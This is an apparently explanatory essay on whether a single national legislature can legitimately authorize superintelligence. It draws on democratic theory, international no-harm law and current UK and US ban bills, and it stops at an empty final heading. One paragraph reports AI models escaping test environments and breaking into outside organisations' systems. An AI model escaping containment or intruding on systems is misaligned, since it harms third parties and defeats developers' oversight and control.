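# Can one national legislature legitimately authorize a technology with global risks?

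## What a national authorization vote would decide, and for whom

Superintelligence usually means AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but the leading AI companies have made it their explicit goal, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), and some of their own staff think it could kill everyone. The risk is global because the worst outcome would reach people in most or all countries, wherever the work took place. National legislatures make most laws, and each answers to the voters of one country. Whether one of them can rightfully authorize a technology that endangers everyone else is a question for political philosophy and international law, and since the autumn of 2026 it has also been an issue in ordinary parliamentary business.

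A legislature authorizes a technology when it passes an act permitting something that the law would otherwise forbid or restrict. Neither Britain nor the United States has passed a law against superintelligence, so a company that sets out to build it in either country needs no special permission. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Both the lack of a law and the president's order allow development to go ahead, but neither is an authorization vote by a legislature. Such a vote is still worth examining because it is the most that a single country acting alone can offer. If an open decision by an elected parliament gives people in other countries no reason to accept the danger, the parliament's silence is unlikely to give them one.

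Such a vote would also have to come early, because a parliament that waited for the finished system might have nothing left to decide. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarizes a report in which a House of Commons committee argues that safeguards must apply while companies are developing a system, not only once they deploy it. The committee had heard that developers cannot reliably recall some models once copies have spread.

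### Three questions that the word "legitimately" runs together

The question of whether a legislature can authorize such a technology may be about whether the vote is lawful at home. That depends on whether the body had the power to decide and followed its own procedure. Even a unanimous vote does not settle this. In November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence, and the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced that she would veto the ordinance. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports that one of her reasons was doubt about what authority the city had to regulate such systems. National parliaments have wider powers than city councils, so the domestic question is usually easier for them, though the US Congress can use only the powers the Constitution gives it, and American courts can strike down its acts.

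Carrying out an act of parliament that is valid under domestic law might still breach the country's obligations to other states. Treaties and customary international law bind the state as a whole, and a government cannot use its own statute to justify breaking a treaty.

A decision is legitimate when people have good reason to accept it as rightfully made. A voter on the losing side of a national election usually has such reasons, because she took part, she may win next time, and the winners must live under the same laws. A shopkeeper in Lagos has none of these reasons to accept a vote in Washington. She may have others, for example if the legislators took her safety seriously or decided openly and on good evidence. The central dispute is whether such reasons are enough when she has no vote.

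The answers can differ. An authorization might be valid at home and break no treaty, because no treaty covers the subject, and still give most of the world no reason to accept it. A government might also shut down a dangerous project without proper domestic authority. That would be unlawful, but people in other countries might welcome it.

### Whose representatives

Political theorists use the word demos for the people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. In a national election, the law defines the demos as, roughly, the adult citizens. They give any consent to risky technologies through representatives. Voters choose a parliament, parliament holds ministers to account, and ministers direct the regulators.

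The Commons committee says ministers must determine what risks society should accept, because they are accountable to Parliament. The government's AI Security Institute should supply the technical evidence, and a regulator should enforce the result. This is a reasonable account of who should decide when a danger is confined to Britain. But when the risk is global, "society" includes billions of people who cannot vote in British elections and so cannot hold those ministers to account.

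Even for a country's own citizens, a vote by their representatives provides somewhat weaker authorization than usual. Voters hold representatives accountable largely by punishing them at the next election if a decision turns out badly, which would be impossible if the outcome killed everyone. Citizens would still have had a share in choosing the people who took the risk, unlike foreigners. One school of thought would close this gap by enlarging the demos, because it holds that everyone affected by a decision should have influence over it (the all-affected principle).

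A national law's force also stops at the border, but the danger does not. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from a campaign group that wants superintelligence banned, would make it an offence to develop it in the United Kingdom but would not cover work done wholly abroad. Most criminal law is territorial in this way. A law permitting superintelligence would likewise lift restrictions only for people working in that country, yet its consequences could fall anywhere. A ban and an authorization therefore affect outsiders differently. Outsiders might regret a national ban if it deprived them of new medicines, but they can hardly complain that it exposes them to a danger they never accepted.

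Even people who want a ban tend to argue from what a government owes its own voters. The article in LabourList calls for an international prohibition on the grounds that governments have the right and responsibility "to protect their citizens". ControlAI's draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace or subvert the country's government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Under a literal reading, a system able to overpower every government except Britain's would fall outside the definition. That case is unlikely, but it shows how naturally a national legislature describes a worldwide danger as a danger to itself.

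### The exposure in numbers

Suppose a country of 345 million people, in a world of 8.3 billion, votes to permit a superintelligence project that has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The 1 per cent figure is an illustration, not a forecast.

Expected deaths are the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people therefore gives 83 million expected deaths, which is an average over a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. About 3.5 million of those expected deaths are in the country that voted and about 79.5 million are abroad, or about 23 foreigners for each citizen (counting every resident as a citizen).

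The ratio of 23 expected deaths abroad to each one at home does not depend on the assumed probability. Write *p* for the probability, *N* for the world's population and *n* for the country's. Expected deaths are *p*(*N* − *n*) abroad and *pn* at home, so the ratio is (*N* − *n*)/*n*, and *p* cancels. The ratio therefore holds even though people disagree widely about *p*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone who puts the probability at one in a hundred thousand should expect 83,000 deaths instead of 83 million, but in the same ratio. The size of the risk matters in deciding whether anyone should take it, but does not change who is exposed without a vote.

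The ratio of people outside the country to people inside it depends on the country's population. For a country of 50 million, it is 165 to one. For a country of 1.4 billion, about the size of India or China, it is still roughly five to one. No existing state contains close to a majority of the people its decision would expose to the risk.

The example also shows how a vote could go wrong without any malice. Legislators might honestly weigh the project's benefits to their own citizens against the expected deaths of those citizens, but they would be counting only about a twenty-fourth of the expected loss. A project could comfortably pass that test and fail badly once all the expected deaths were counted. A full assessment would also have to include the benefits to people in other countries. However, each citizen faces the same 1 per cent risk as each foreigner. The legislators and their families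 are therefore at risk too, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful that they would lack if they were voting on a factory whose smoke blew only across the border.

AI systems have already caused harms short of extinction that spread beyond the company testing them. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It says Anthropic then found that its own models had reached the internet during tests and broken into three organisations. An agent that can get from one company's test environment into another company's servers over the internet can also do so across national borders.

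The British government has made this point in general terms. Lord Leong, speaking on its behalf, told the House of Lords that AI risks "do not respect national borders", according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026).

### Where matters stood in early December 2026

The best-known call for public consent was an October 2025 open letter on superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who also signed, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that the letter calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it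 can be developed safely and there is "widespread public consent".

He does not say whether he means the public of the country where the work happens, the public of each country taken separately, or humanity as a whole. If 60 per cent of the people in the country of 345 million were in favour, they would be a national majority but only about 2.5 per cent of humanity. It is also unclear what would count as consent, because an opinion poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could easily give different answers.

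Two bills would turn the prohibition into national law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one in Britain on 8 September 2026, under a rule that lets backbenchers argue briefly for new legislation. ControlAI wrote the draft behind it, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls a domestic ban "a first step toward an international agreement". The draft would punish developing, deploying or operating superintelligence with up to life imprisonment, and would fine companies up to £18 million or a tenth of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide prohibition, with inspections and measures to bring in states that stay outside, and convene an international meeting of ministers every six months. The only foreign governments the draft names for the Home Secretary to engage are Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States,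 Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It lets the Home Secretary decide which others to approach.

The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems partly by their ability to match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and partly by their capacity to bring about "the disempowerment of humanity", a broader notion of the victim than the British draft's. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. It would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements and through export controls, which the US can impose without other countries' consent.

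Neither bill had become law. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, and that the government said it did not. The second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principle, was due on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) shows other backbench bills at the top of that day's list. The first of them, on housing, stalled, and its sponsor blamed ministers, according to ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026). That report does not mention Sobel's bill, and what happened to it that day remains unconfirmed.

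Sobel's bill probably did not advance, though this is a guess based on parliamentary procedure. Parallel Parliament explains that a backbench bill without a high place on the list seldom advances unless everyone agrees to it. Its record of a single sitting, *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025), shows one bill after another put off to a later Friday when members called out "Object". Sobel's bill was most likely put off in the same way or never came up.

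Both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill were still in committee after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In September, John Kennedy had sought unanimous consent to advance a milder AI "kill switch" bill, but the Senate blocked it, The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

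The British and American governments were meanwhile moving apart. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he would use Britain's year at the head of the G20 group of the largest economies to seek a "Manchester compact" on human control. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted this with Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the technology's future, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That phrase refers to several governments but only one public, although a government that serves its own public can still endanger people in other countries.

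None of the coverage of these bills mentions a legislature that has voted to authorize superintelligence. This doesn't prove that none has, but it fits current law, since a legislature has little reason to permit something it has never banned. Passing either bill would create a ban that a later vote could lift. As Landes notes, if Congress banned superintelligence, only Congress could lift the ban. A vote to lift it would be an authorization in the full sense. Nothing in ControlAI's draft would prevent a later Parliament from lifting a British ban, or require it to consult anyone abroad first.

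## The view that a national vote is enough

Some people would say that if Congress voted to lift a ban on superintelligence, no one would need any further permission to build it. They would argue that Americans had decided through their elected representatives, and that people in other countries have no claim to a share in the decision because they have no claim to vote for Congress. Few writers defend the view in such a simple form. The best case for it draws on democratic theory, a presumption in international law, and the way states have treated risky technologies in the past.

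### A people that can remove its government

Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the demos should be the people of a territorial state. She bases this on political equality, which she thinks a system must have to be a democracy, rather than on national pride or the mere fact that states exist. Citizens need equal rights to vote, speak and assemble. They also need a roughly equal chance to influence the outcome, which large gaps in money, knowledge and spare time take away. Someone has to define and enforce these rights, and in the modern world that is mainly the state.

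Equality also depends on solidarity, which for Song means giving some weight to each other's interests for their own sake. A voter who gives way today has to trust that others will give way to her later, and richer citizens have to be willing to pay for programmes that help poorer ones take part. The political theorist David Miller thinks this solidarity comes from a shared nationality. Song leaves its source open, but she shares his worry that it weakens as the group grows.

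If the demos changed with every decision, its members would never build that trust, and their representatives would not know in advance whom they answered to. A single world electorate would be stable, but each vote would have almost no influence. Song, following Kant, also fears that a world state would become a tyranny with more means of coercion than any existing government.

The November 2026 US midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, show the kind of control that voters can have over a national government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. No electorate can vote out the officials of an international agency in this way.

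All this is a good reason not to give the shopkeeper in Lagos a vote for Congress, but it doesn't show that Congress has the right to endanger her. If a family in a terraced house votes unanimously to keep explosives in the cellar, the neighbours can still object, even though they have no right to vote in the family's decisions.

Taxing citizens differs in kind from permitting a risk to people in other countries. When a legislature taxes its citizens, it uses an authority to impose duties on them, and their part in electing it helps to justify that authority. When it permits something that might kill people elsewhere, it claims to be free of a duty not to endanger them. Its citizens cannot vote that duty away, just as a debtor cannot cancel a debt by deciding not to pay, because only the people who are owed a duty can waive it.

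A defender can point out that the neighbours and the family live under the same city council and courts, which decide what anyone may keep in a cellar. Countries have no comparable authority above them, but somebody must still judge which risks to allow, and an elected parliament is at least accountable to its own voters. Those voters' worries may be local, however. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), American communities have criticised data centres for noise and pollution, and midterm voters in both parties opposed their unrestricted growth.

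Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, offers a more principled reply. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, he argues that a state's democratic legitimacy depends only on its own citizens. If outsiders had to accept its authority too, he thinks, the question of legitimacy could never be settled. This is persuasive if legitimacy means the right to rule. Congress does not govern Nigerians, so it does not have to justify its authority to them. But they would want a reason to accept a danger, and Congress's right to govern Americans does not give them one.

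Song accepts that powerful states impose burdens on outsiders, and she looks for ways to address this while keeping the demos national. States could limit themselves by treaty, or two countries could give each other's representatives seats in their parliaments, perhaps with votes on some questions. Song reports that Miller would let foreign representatives speak in the legislature but not vote. She also suggests forums in which randomly chosen citizens of the countries concerned deliberate together, and she warns that powerful states might treat foreign representation as a token gesture. Under most of these proposals the final vote would still be national, but anyone who accepts them concedes that the vote alone is not enough.

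### Deciding who is affected

Anyone who wants to give a vote to everyone a decision affects must first say who those people are. That requires a theory of which interests matter, and people disagree about this as much as about anything else in politics. An American tariff may put a Brazilian steelworker out of work, reduce a Canadian firm's profits and offend a French economist. Whoever decided which of them could vote would hold a great deal of power. That decision would also affect people, who by the same principle should have a vote on it, and someone would then have to decide who could take part in that vote.

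Song explains that Robert Goodin found a related circularity in the all-affected principle. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. Goodin's solution is to include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question, which gives virtually everyone in the world a vote on everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, and that it leaves the principle unable to serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries.

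Other theorists would give more votes to people with more at stake. Song notes that this could give Latin Americans a greater say than US citizens over some American trade decisions. She also expects that, if the electorate depended on who was affected, people would spend most of their political energy fighting over who could vote rather than over the policy itself. Defenders of national decision-making prefer fixed borders to such disputes, even if those borders were drawn arbitrarily.

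These difficulties matter least, however, for superintelligence. A project that might kill everyone affects everyone under any plausible theory of interests, because any such theory counts staying alive as an interest. The electorate for every such decision would therefore be everyone, so Song's objection to shifting electorates does not apply, although her objection to very large ones still does.

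A defender can answer that the danger is in dispute, so saying that everyone is affected already takes a side. Almost any policy carries some remote chance of catastrophe. A vaccine laboratory might leak, for example, but a parliament that funds one does not ask the rest of the world to vote on it. Somebody has to decide how large the chance must be before everyone counts as affected. An elected parliament arguably has a better claim to decide this than a panel of experts, or than a world vote in which dictatorships would report the wishes of people they do not allow to vote freely.

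This reply is strong for borderline risks, but not for a parliament that accepts the danger and goes ahead anyway. In borderline cases, courts do sort strong claims of injury from weak ones, a comparison Song takes from the theorist Ian Shapiro, but she thinks this would be much harder across borders. If legislators believe, as in the earlier illustration, that a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, they cannot also claim to be unsure whether it affects foreigners. The difficulty of holding a world vote is a reason not to hold one, but it does not reduce the risk to the other 7.96 billion people.

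### What no rule forbids

In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. The case went to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court. In 1927 its judges split six to six, and the court's president cast the deciding vote for Turkey. The court held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. International lawyers have drawn from this the general principle that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid.

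Since no treaty covers superintelligence, a state may on this principle develop it, or let its companies do so, without asking anyone's leave.

The case fits this argument awkwardly. The judges had to decide whether Turkey could prosecute a foreigner, not whether one country may endanger another's people. They ruled for Turkey, whose people had died, partly because the collision took effect on a Turkish ship, which they treated like Turkish territory. They also held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. A state that relies on the principle today must also take account of the no-harm rule, which requires it to take care that activities under its control do not significantly harm other states.

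Even a lawful act may not be legitimate. Bruno Simma, a judge on the World Court, made a similar point in 2010, when the court advised on Kosovo's declaration of independence. He criticized his colleagues for treating the absence of a prohibition as decisive, although international law might tolerate an act without positively permitting it. A government that relied on the *Lotus* principle to justify a superintelligence project would show, at most, that no court could stop it.

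There is a better argument for the principle than the case itself. Without the principle, a powerful country could accuse a weaker one of breaking rules that nobody had ever agreed to. The principle lets states know what binds them, and those that want a new restriction can negotiate a treaty. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the country that creates the risk can refuse the restriction, even though the countries exposed to the risk cannot opt out of it.

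### The American government's case

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said the administration's responsibility was to make sure that AI benefited "all of our fellow citizens". He said heavy regulation encouraged centralisation and made it more likely that someone would use AI for tyranny, and he preferred to rely on the independence and sovereignty of nations. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endangered progress.

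Kratsios (2026) argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that AI governance has to serve the particular needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He told other governments that joining international efforts could mean sacrificing their national self-determination. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, in June offered "innovation sovereignty", a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, as an alternative to global governance.

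Local rules make sense for schools, languages and personal data, where countries want different things, but they make less sense for a system that might kill everyone, which no country wants. The law professors Martin and Kelly, in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, base their proposal for a binding international regime on a similar distinction. The regime would cover only artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of problems. A regime that narrow would affect few of the choices Kratsios wants to keep local.

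Kratsios could reply that the danger is imaginary. If he is right, the question of legitimacy hardly arises, since there is no global risk for Congress to authorize. That reply would defend the administration's policy, but it would not support the view that a national vote is enough, because that view has to hold when the danger is real. Kratsios hoped American legislators would write a framework to protect children, intellectual property, workers and communities, and to prevent censorship, but he did not mention danger to people abroad.

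Donald Trump continued to oppose international regulation of AI through the autumn of 2026. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). He has long warned that such regulation could make America lose its race with China.

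The next day, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, according to KJZZ, which reported that he gave no details. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described one understanding between the two presidents, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. So the administration objects to control by international bodies, but it will make bargains with a rival government. That is close to the self-limitation by treaty that Song recommends, though nothing announced so far amounts to a treaty.

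At home, the US administration relies on an accord with six technology companies. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January. The accord is an arrangement between the White House and the companies, without the vote of Congress on which the national view depends.

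### Precedent and shared benefits

Countries have rarely asked foreigners for consent before adopting a dangerous technology. Britain opened its nuclear power station at Calder Hall in 1956 without a vote in Ireland. In 1976, when some biologists feared that moving genes between species might create new diseases, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for such experiments. Scientists from other countries had joined the debate, but the public in those countries had no vote. Both technologies spread around the world. A defender of the national view can fairly ask why AI should need foreign consent when reactors and gene-splicing did not.

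A state's past actions show that it had the power to act, but they are evidence of legitimacy only if the people exposed to the risks came to accept them. The record on that is mixed. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor spread fallout across Europe in April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents that might cross borders. They did not demand a vote on each other's reactors, which supports the view that a national vote is enough, but the convention shows that they did not consider a reactor solely the concern of the country that owned it.

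Some governments deny that they ever accepted the practice. At the United Nations meeting where Kratsios spoke, Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that Africa had suffered after every critical invention, citing the ships that carried Africans into slavery and the gunpowder that killed them. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for AI. Pakistan's defence minister wanted AI governance to rest on the legitimacy of the UN system, and China supported a central role for the UN. These speakers were more concerned with military uses and unequal access than with superintelligence, and several of their governments are unreliable guides to what their own people want, but their statements cannot be described as acceptance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported a year later that much of the world thought AI needed global governance.

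Defenders can also say that foreigners share in the gains. Kratsios told his audience in New Delhi that a billion people used America's leading AI platforms, more than three quarters of them from other countries. Those foreign users are only about one in ten of the people who live outside the United States, and the rest would bear the same risk of extinction without using the product. Even for users, choosing a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing to whatever its maker builds next.

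The argument from benefits does have force, but how much depends partly on how far foreigners share in the benefits. Let *b* be the benefit of a project to each citizen of the country that votes, and *c* the expected loss to each person on Earth, measured in the same units. Legislators who consider only their own citizens will approve the project if *b* is greater than *c*. If each foreigner gets a fraction *k* of what each citizen gets, the world as a whole gains only if *nb* + (*N* − *n*)*kb* is greater than *Nc*, where *N* is the world's population and *n* the country's, as before.

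If foreigners benefit as much as citizens (*k* = 1), the two tests agree, so a selfish legislature would reach the same answer as an impartial one. For the country of 345 million in the earlier example, if foreigners get half as much, *b* has to be nearly twice *c* before the world gains overall. If they get a tenth as much, *b* has to be about seven times *c*, and if they get nothing, 24 times. The view that a national vote is enough therefore looks strongest when the voting country is sure to share the gains widely.

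Even then, a person might reasonably refuse to gamble with her life when the average outcome is favourable, and other people's judgment that the odds are good does not mean she agreed. Parliaments regularly make this sort of choice for their own dissenters, as a defender may point out, but those dissenters had a vote, unlike people in other countries.

Foreigners also have no control over whether a country shares the technology's benefits. In February Kratsios promised partner countries that American companies could build AI infrastructure for them to own. In November Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ. Americans who dislike the change can vote against the politicians responsible, but people in the partner countries cannot.

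## The view that a national vote is enough if duties to other countries are met

On this view, a national legislature can legitimately decide alone whether to permit superintelligence, provided it meets its duties to the people abroad whom its decision endangers. Congress would not need the agreement of a shopkeeper in Lagos, but it would have to weigh her interests, give her a hearing and take proper care not to harm her. The view avoids the difficulties of a world electorate while accepting that a legislature cannot vote away its duties to foreigners. International law already places similar conditions on governments that permit dangerous industries, so the view can be tested against real cases.

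### Sovereigns as trustees

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti makes an influential argument that governments should act as trustees for everyone their policies might affect, as well as for their own citizens. He compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate that rivers or deserts separate from other properties, but countries now affect each other much more closely.

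Benvenisti's *AJIL Symposium* (2013), a summary he wrote for a law blog, gives three grounds for duties to other countries. First, peoples have a right to control their own lives, and they can lose that control if every nation decides alone. Second, governments must recognize the equal moral worth of all people, so they have to justify treating foreigners differently. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes outsiders an explanation for keeping part of it to itself. The third ground is relevant to software because a country's exclusive control of its territory stops other countries from coming in to shut down a dangerous project.

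The duties he derives bind legislatures as well as ministers and courts, whether or not other countries reciprocate. A state must take foreigners' interests into account, give a voice to everyone its policies affect, and accommodate foreigners when it loses nothing by doing so. In catastrophes it may have to accommodate them even at a loss to itself. It is somewhat accountable to outsiders, but they do not get a vote. A congressional committee considering whether to lift a ban on superintelligence could take evidence from foreign governments and citizens, then publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting what they said.

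Benvenisti lets states give priority to their own citizens, but when a risk is global, most of the loss they must weigh can still be abroad. If legislators count each foreigner's life as a fraction *w* of a citizen's, the expected loss they must weigh is *p*(*n* + *w*(*N* − *n*)), with the other symbols as before. In the country of 345 million, legislators who give foreigners a tenth of the weight of citizens must weigh the equivalent of 11.4 million deaths, compared with 3.5 million if they ignored foreigners. About 70 per cent of that larger total is abroad. Citizens make up most of the weighted loss only if each foreigner counts for less than a twenty-third of a citizen, which is hard to reconcile with equal moral worth.

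McCrudden (2013), replying to Benvenisti in *AJIL Symposium*, notes that one can test the argument against intuitions as well as discuss it in the abstract. The family with explosives in its cellar is a useful test. If they invite the neighbours in, listen to every objection and explain why the explosives are staying, they have behaved better than if they had said nothing. But this does not make the cellar safe, which is what the neighbours mainly want.

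Benvenisti's minimal duties are mostly about procedure. He expects that officials who must listen to people and answer to them will make better-informed and fairer decisions. This is plausible when those people can go to court or vote the officials out, but most foreigners can do neither. The middle view therefore needs a duty of care as well as a duty to listen, and the no-harm rule in international law is one such duty.

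### How the no-harm rule developed

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. A private company ran the smelter, but the tribunal made Canada responsible for ensuring that the company complied. This matters for AI because private companies do most AI development. However, the tribunal was dealing with damage that had already occurred, and it required clear and convincing evidence. It also let the smelter keep operating under controls.

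The Corfu Channel case concerned two British destroyers that struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing more than forty sailors. The World Court did not establish who laid the mines, but it held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships, a duty it based on "elementary considerations of humanity". The judgment extended the rule beyond pollution to any state that knowingly lets others use its territory to violate another state's rights. By the same reasoning, a government that learned that a company was about to lose control of a dangerous system would have to warn other countries.

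Both rulings settled disputes between two states. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the World Court recognized a general obligation on states to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. But the judges split seven to seven, and on the president's casting vote the court declined to say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its own survival was at stake. If a government believed it would be destroyed unless it built superintelligence before a rival did, it might hope for the same latitude.

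In Pulp Mills (2010), the International Court of Justice considered a case in which Uruguay had authorized two mills on a river it shares with Argentina without first giving the two countries' joint commission the information that a treaty required. The court held that this broke Uruguay's procedural duties, whether or not the mills polluted the river. It found that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution, and the one mill that had been built kept running. The court also held that general international law now requires an environmental assessment before an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border.

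In July 2025 the court advised unanimously that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. Due diligence means making proper efforts, without guaranteeing success. The court called the standard stringent and said a state could break the law by licensing fossil fuel exploration or failing to regulate companies. It also said states owe these duties to all other states. The opinion thus applies the rule to a danger that reaches every country and has millions of separate causes. But it is advisory, and it rests on a scientific consensus about warming that has no equivalent for superintelligence.

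The opinion also uses the phrase "trustees of humanity". In *Trustees of Humanity* (2026), Benvenisti argues that the phrase supports his theory because it rejects the idea that a government's responsibilities are purely domestic. He acknowledges that it appears in a discussion of fairness between generations. It is therefore weaker support for the claim that a parliament must hear foreigners who are alive now.

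### A procedure for permitting dangerous projects

These cases give a legislature only scattered guidance about what to do before it votes. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out a fuller procedure in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), which cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk significant harm to other states. Pemmaraju, who guided the drafting as special rapporteur, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the UN General Assembly took note of them in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, and the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no treaties based on them. Some of the steps restate existing law, and others are proposals.

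The articles would cover the country of 345 million even if its legislators thought disaster unlikely. The Commission defines risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and it considers the probability and size of the harm together. If one simply multiplies the two, a project with a one-in-80-million chance of killing everyone is as bad for foreigners as a factory certain to kill a hundred of them. A 1 per cent chance is far higher. The Commission gives no numerical threshold and does not want the rules to cover virtually every activity, but a 1 per cent risk of extinction would meet any sensible threshold.

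A government could not avoid its duties to other countries by denying that the danger exists. The test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a state may be creating a risk even if its officials underestimate it. This test is hard to apply to AI because well-informed observers disagree about the danger.

The country would first have to require prior authorization for the project. The Commission counts any government permission as authorization, whether an agency's licence or an act of parliament. The requirement would have to cover work already under way and major changes to it, and the government would have to stop a company that broke the terms. If the danger is real, Britain and the United States already fall short of this requirement, because they let companies decide whether to proceed.

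The next duty is to assess the possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad. The Commission observes that the company running a project normally carries out the assessment under official guidelines, but the Commission expects the government to have the results checked and to accept responsibility for the conclusions. A legislature could not simply adopt an AI developer's estimate of 1 per cent and blame the developer if it was wrong.

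If the assessment shows a significant risk, the country must notify every state likely to be affected (for superintelligence, all of them) and send it the technical information. The country must then wait up to six months for their replies before it decides. A state that learns of a project without being notified can ask for the same treatment if it documents its reasons, and during the talks it can ask for a suspension "for a reasonable period".

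The article on secrecy could seriously weaken this step. A country may withhold information that is vital to national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, and governments and companies could claim that most details of an advanced AI system qualify. The country would still have to cooperate in good faith and disclose as much as it can. The Commission's examples of what it could disclose are a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm. Other governments might therefore learn that the project could kill their people without getting enough information to check the risk estimate.

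The Commission also wants states to inform the public likely to be affected, including people abroad, and to find out their views. The shopkeeper in Lagos might get her information through the Nigerian government. Asking for foreigners' views is the closest the procedure comes to Benvenisti's idea of giving them a voice, but the legal standing of the article calling for this is doubtful. Argentina relied on it in Pulp Mills, among other texts, and the World Court found that none of them obliged Uruguay to consult the people living nearby.

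Any affected state can then demand consultations, and both sides must seek an equitable balance of interests. The factors include the degree of risk, the means of preventing or repairing the harm, the project's importance to the country that wants it, and whether that country could get similar results more safely. Two of these count heavily against superintelligence, since nobody can repair an extinction and less powerful AI might provide many of the same benefits. But a project that seemed likely to cure common diseases would have great social importance. The Commission assigns no weights to the factors, so two honest governments could use the same list and reach opposite conclusions.

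### When the other countries still object

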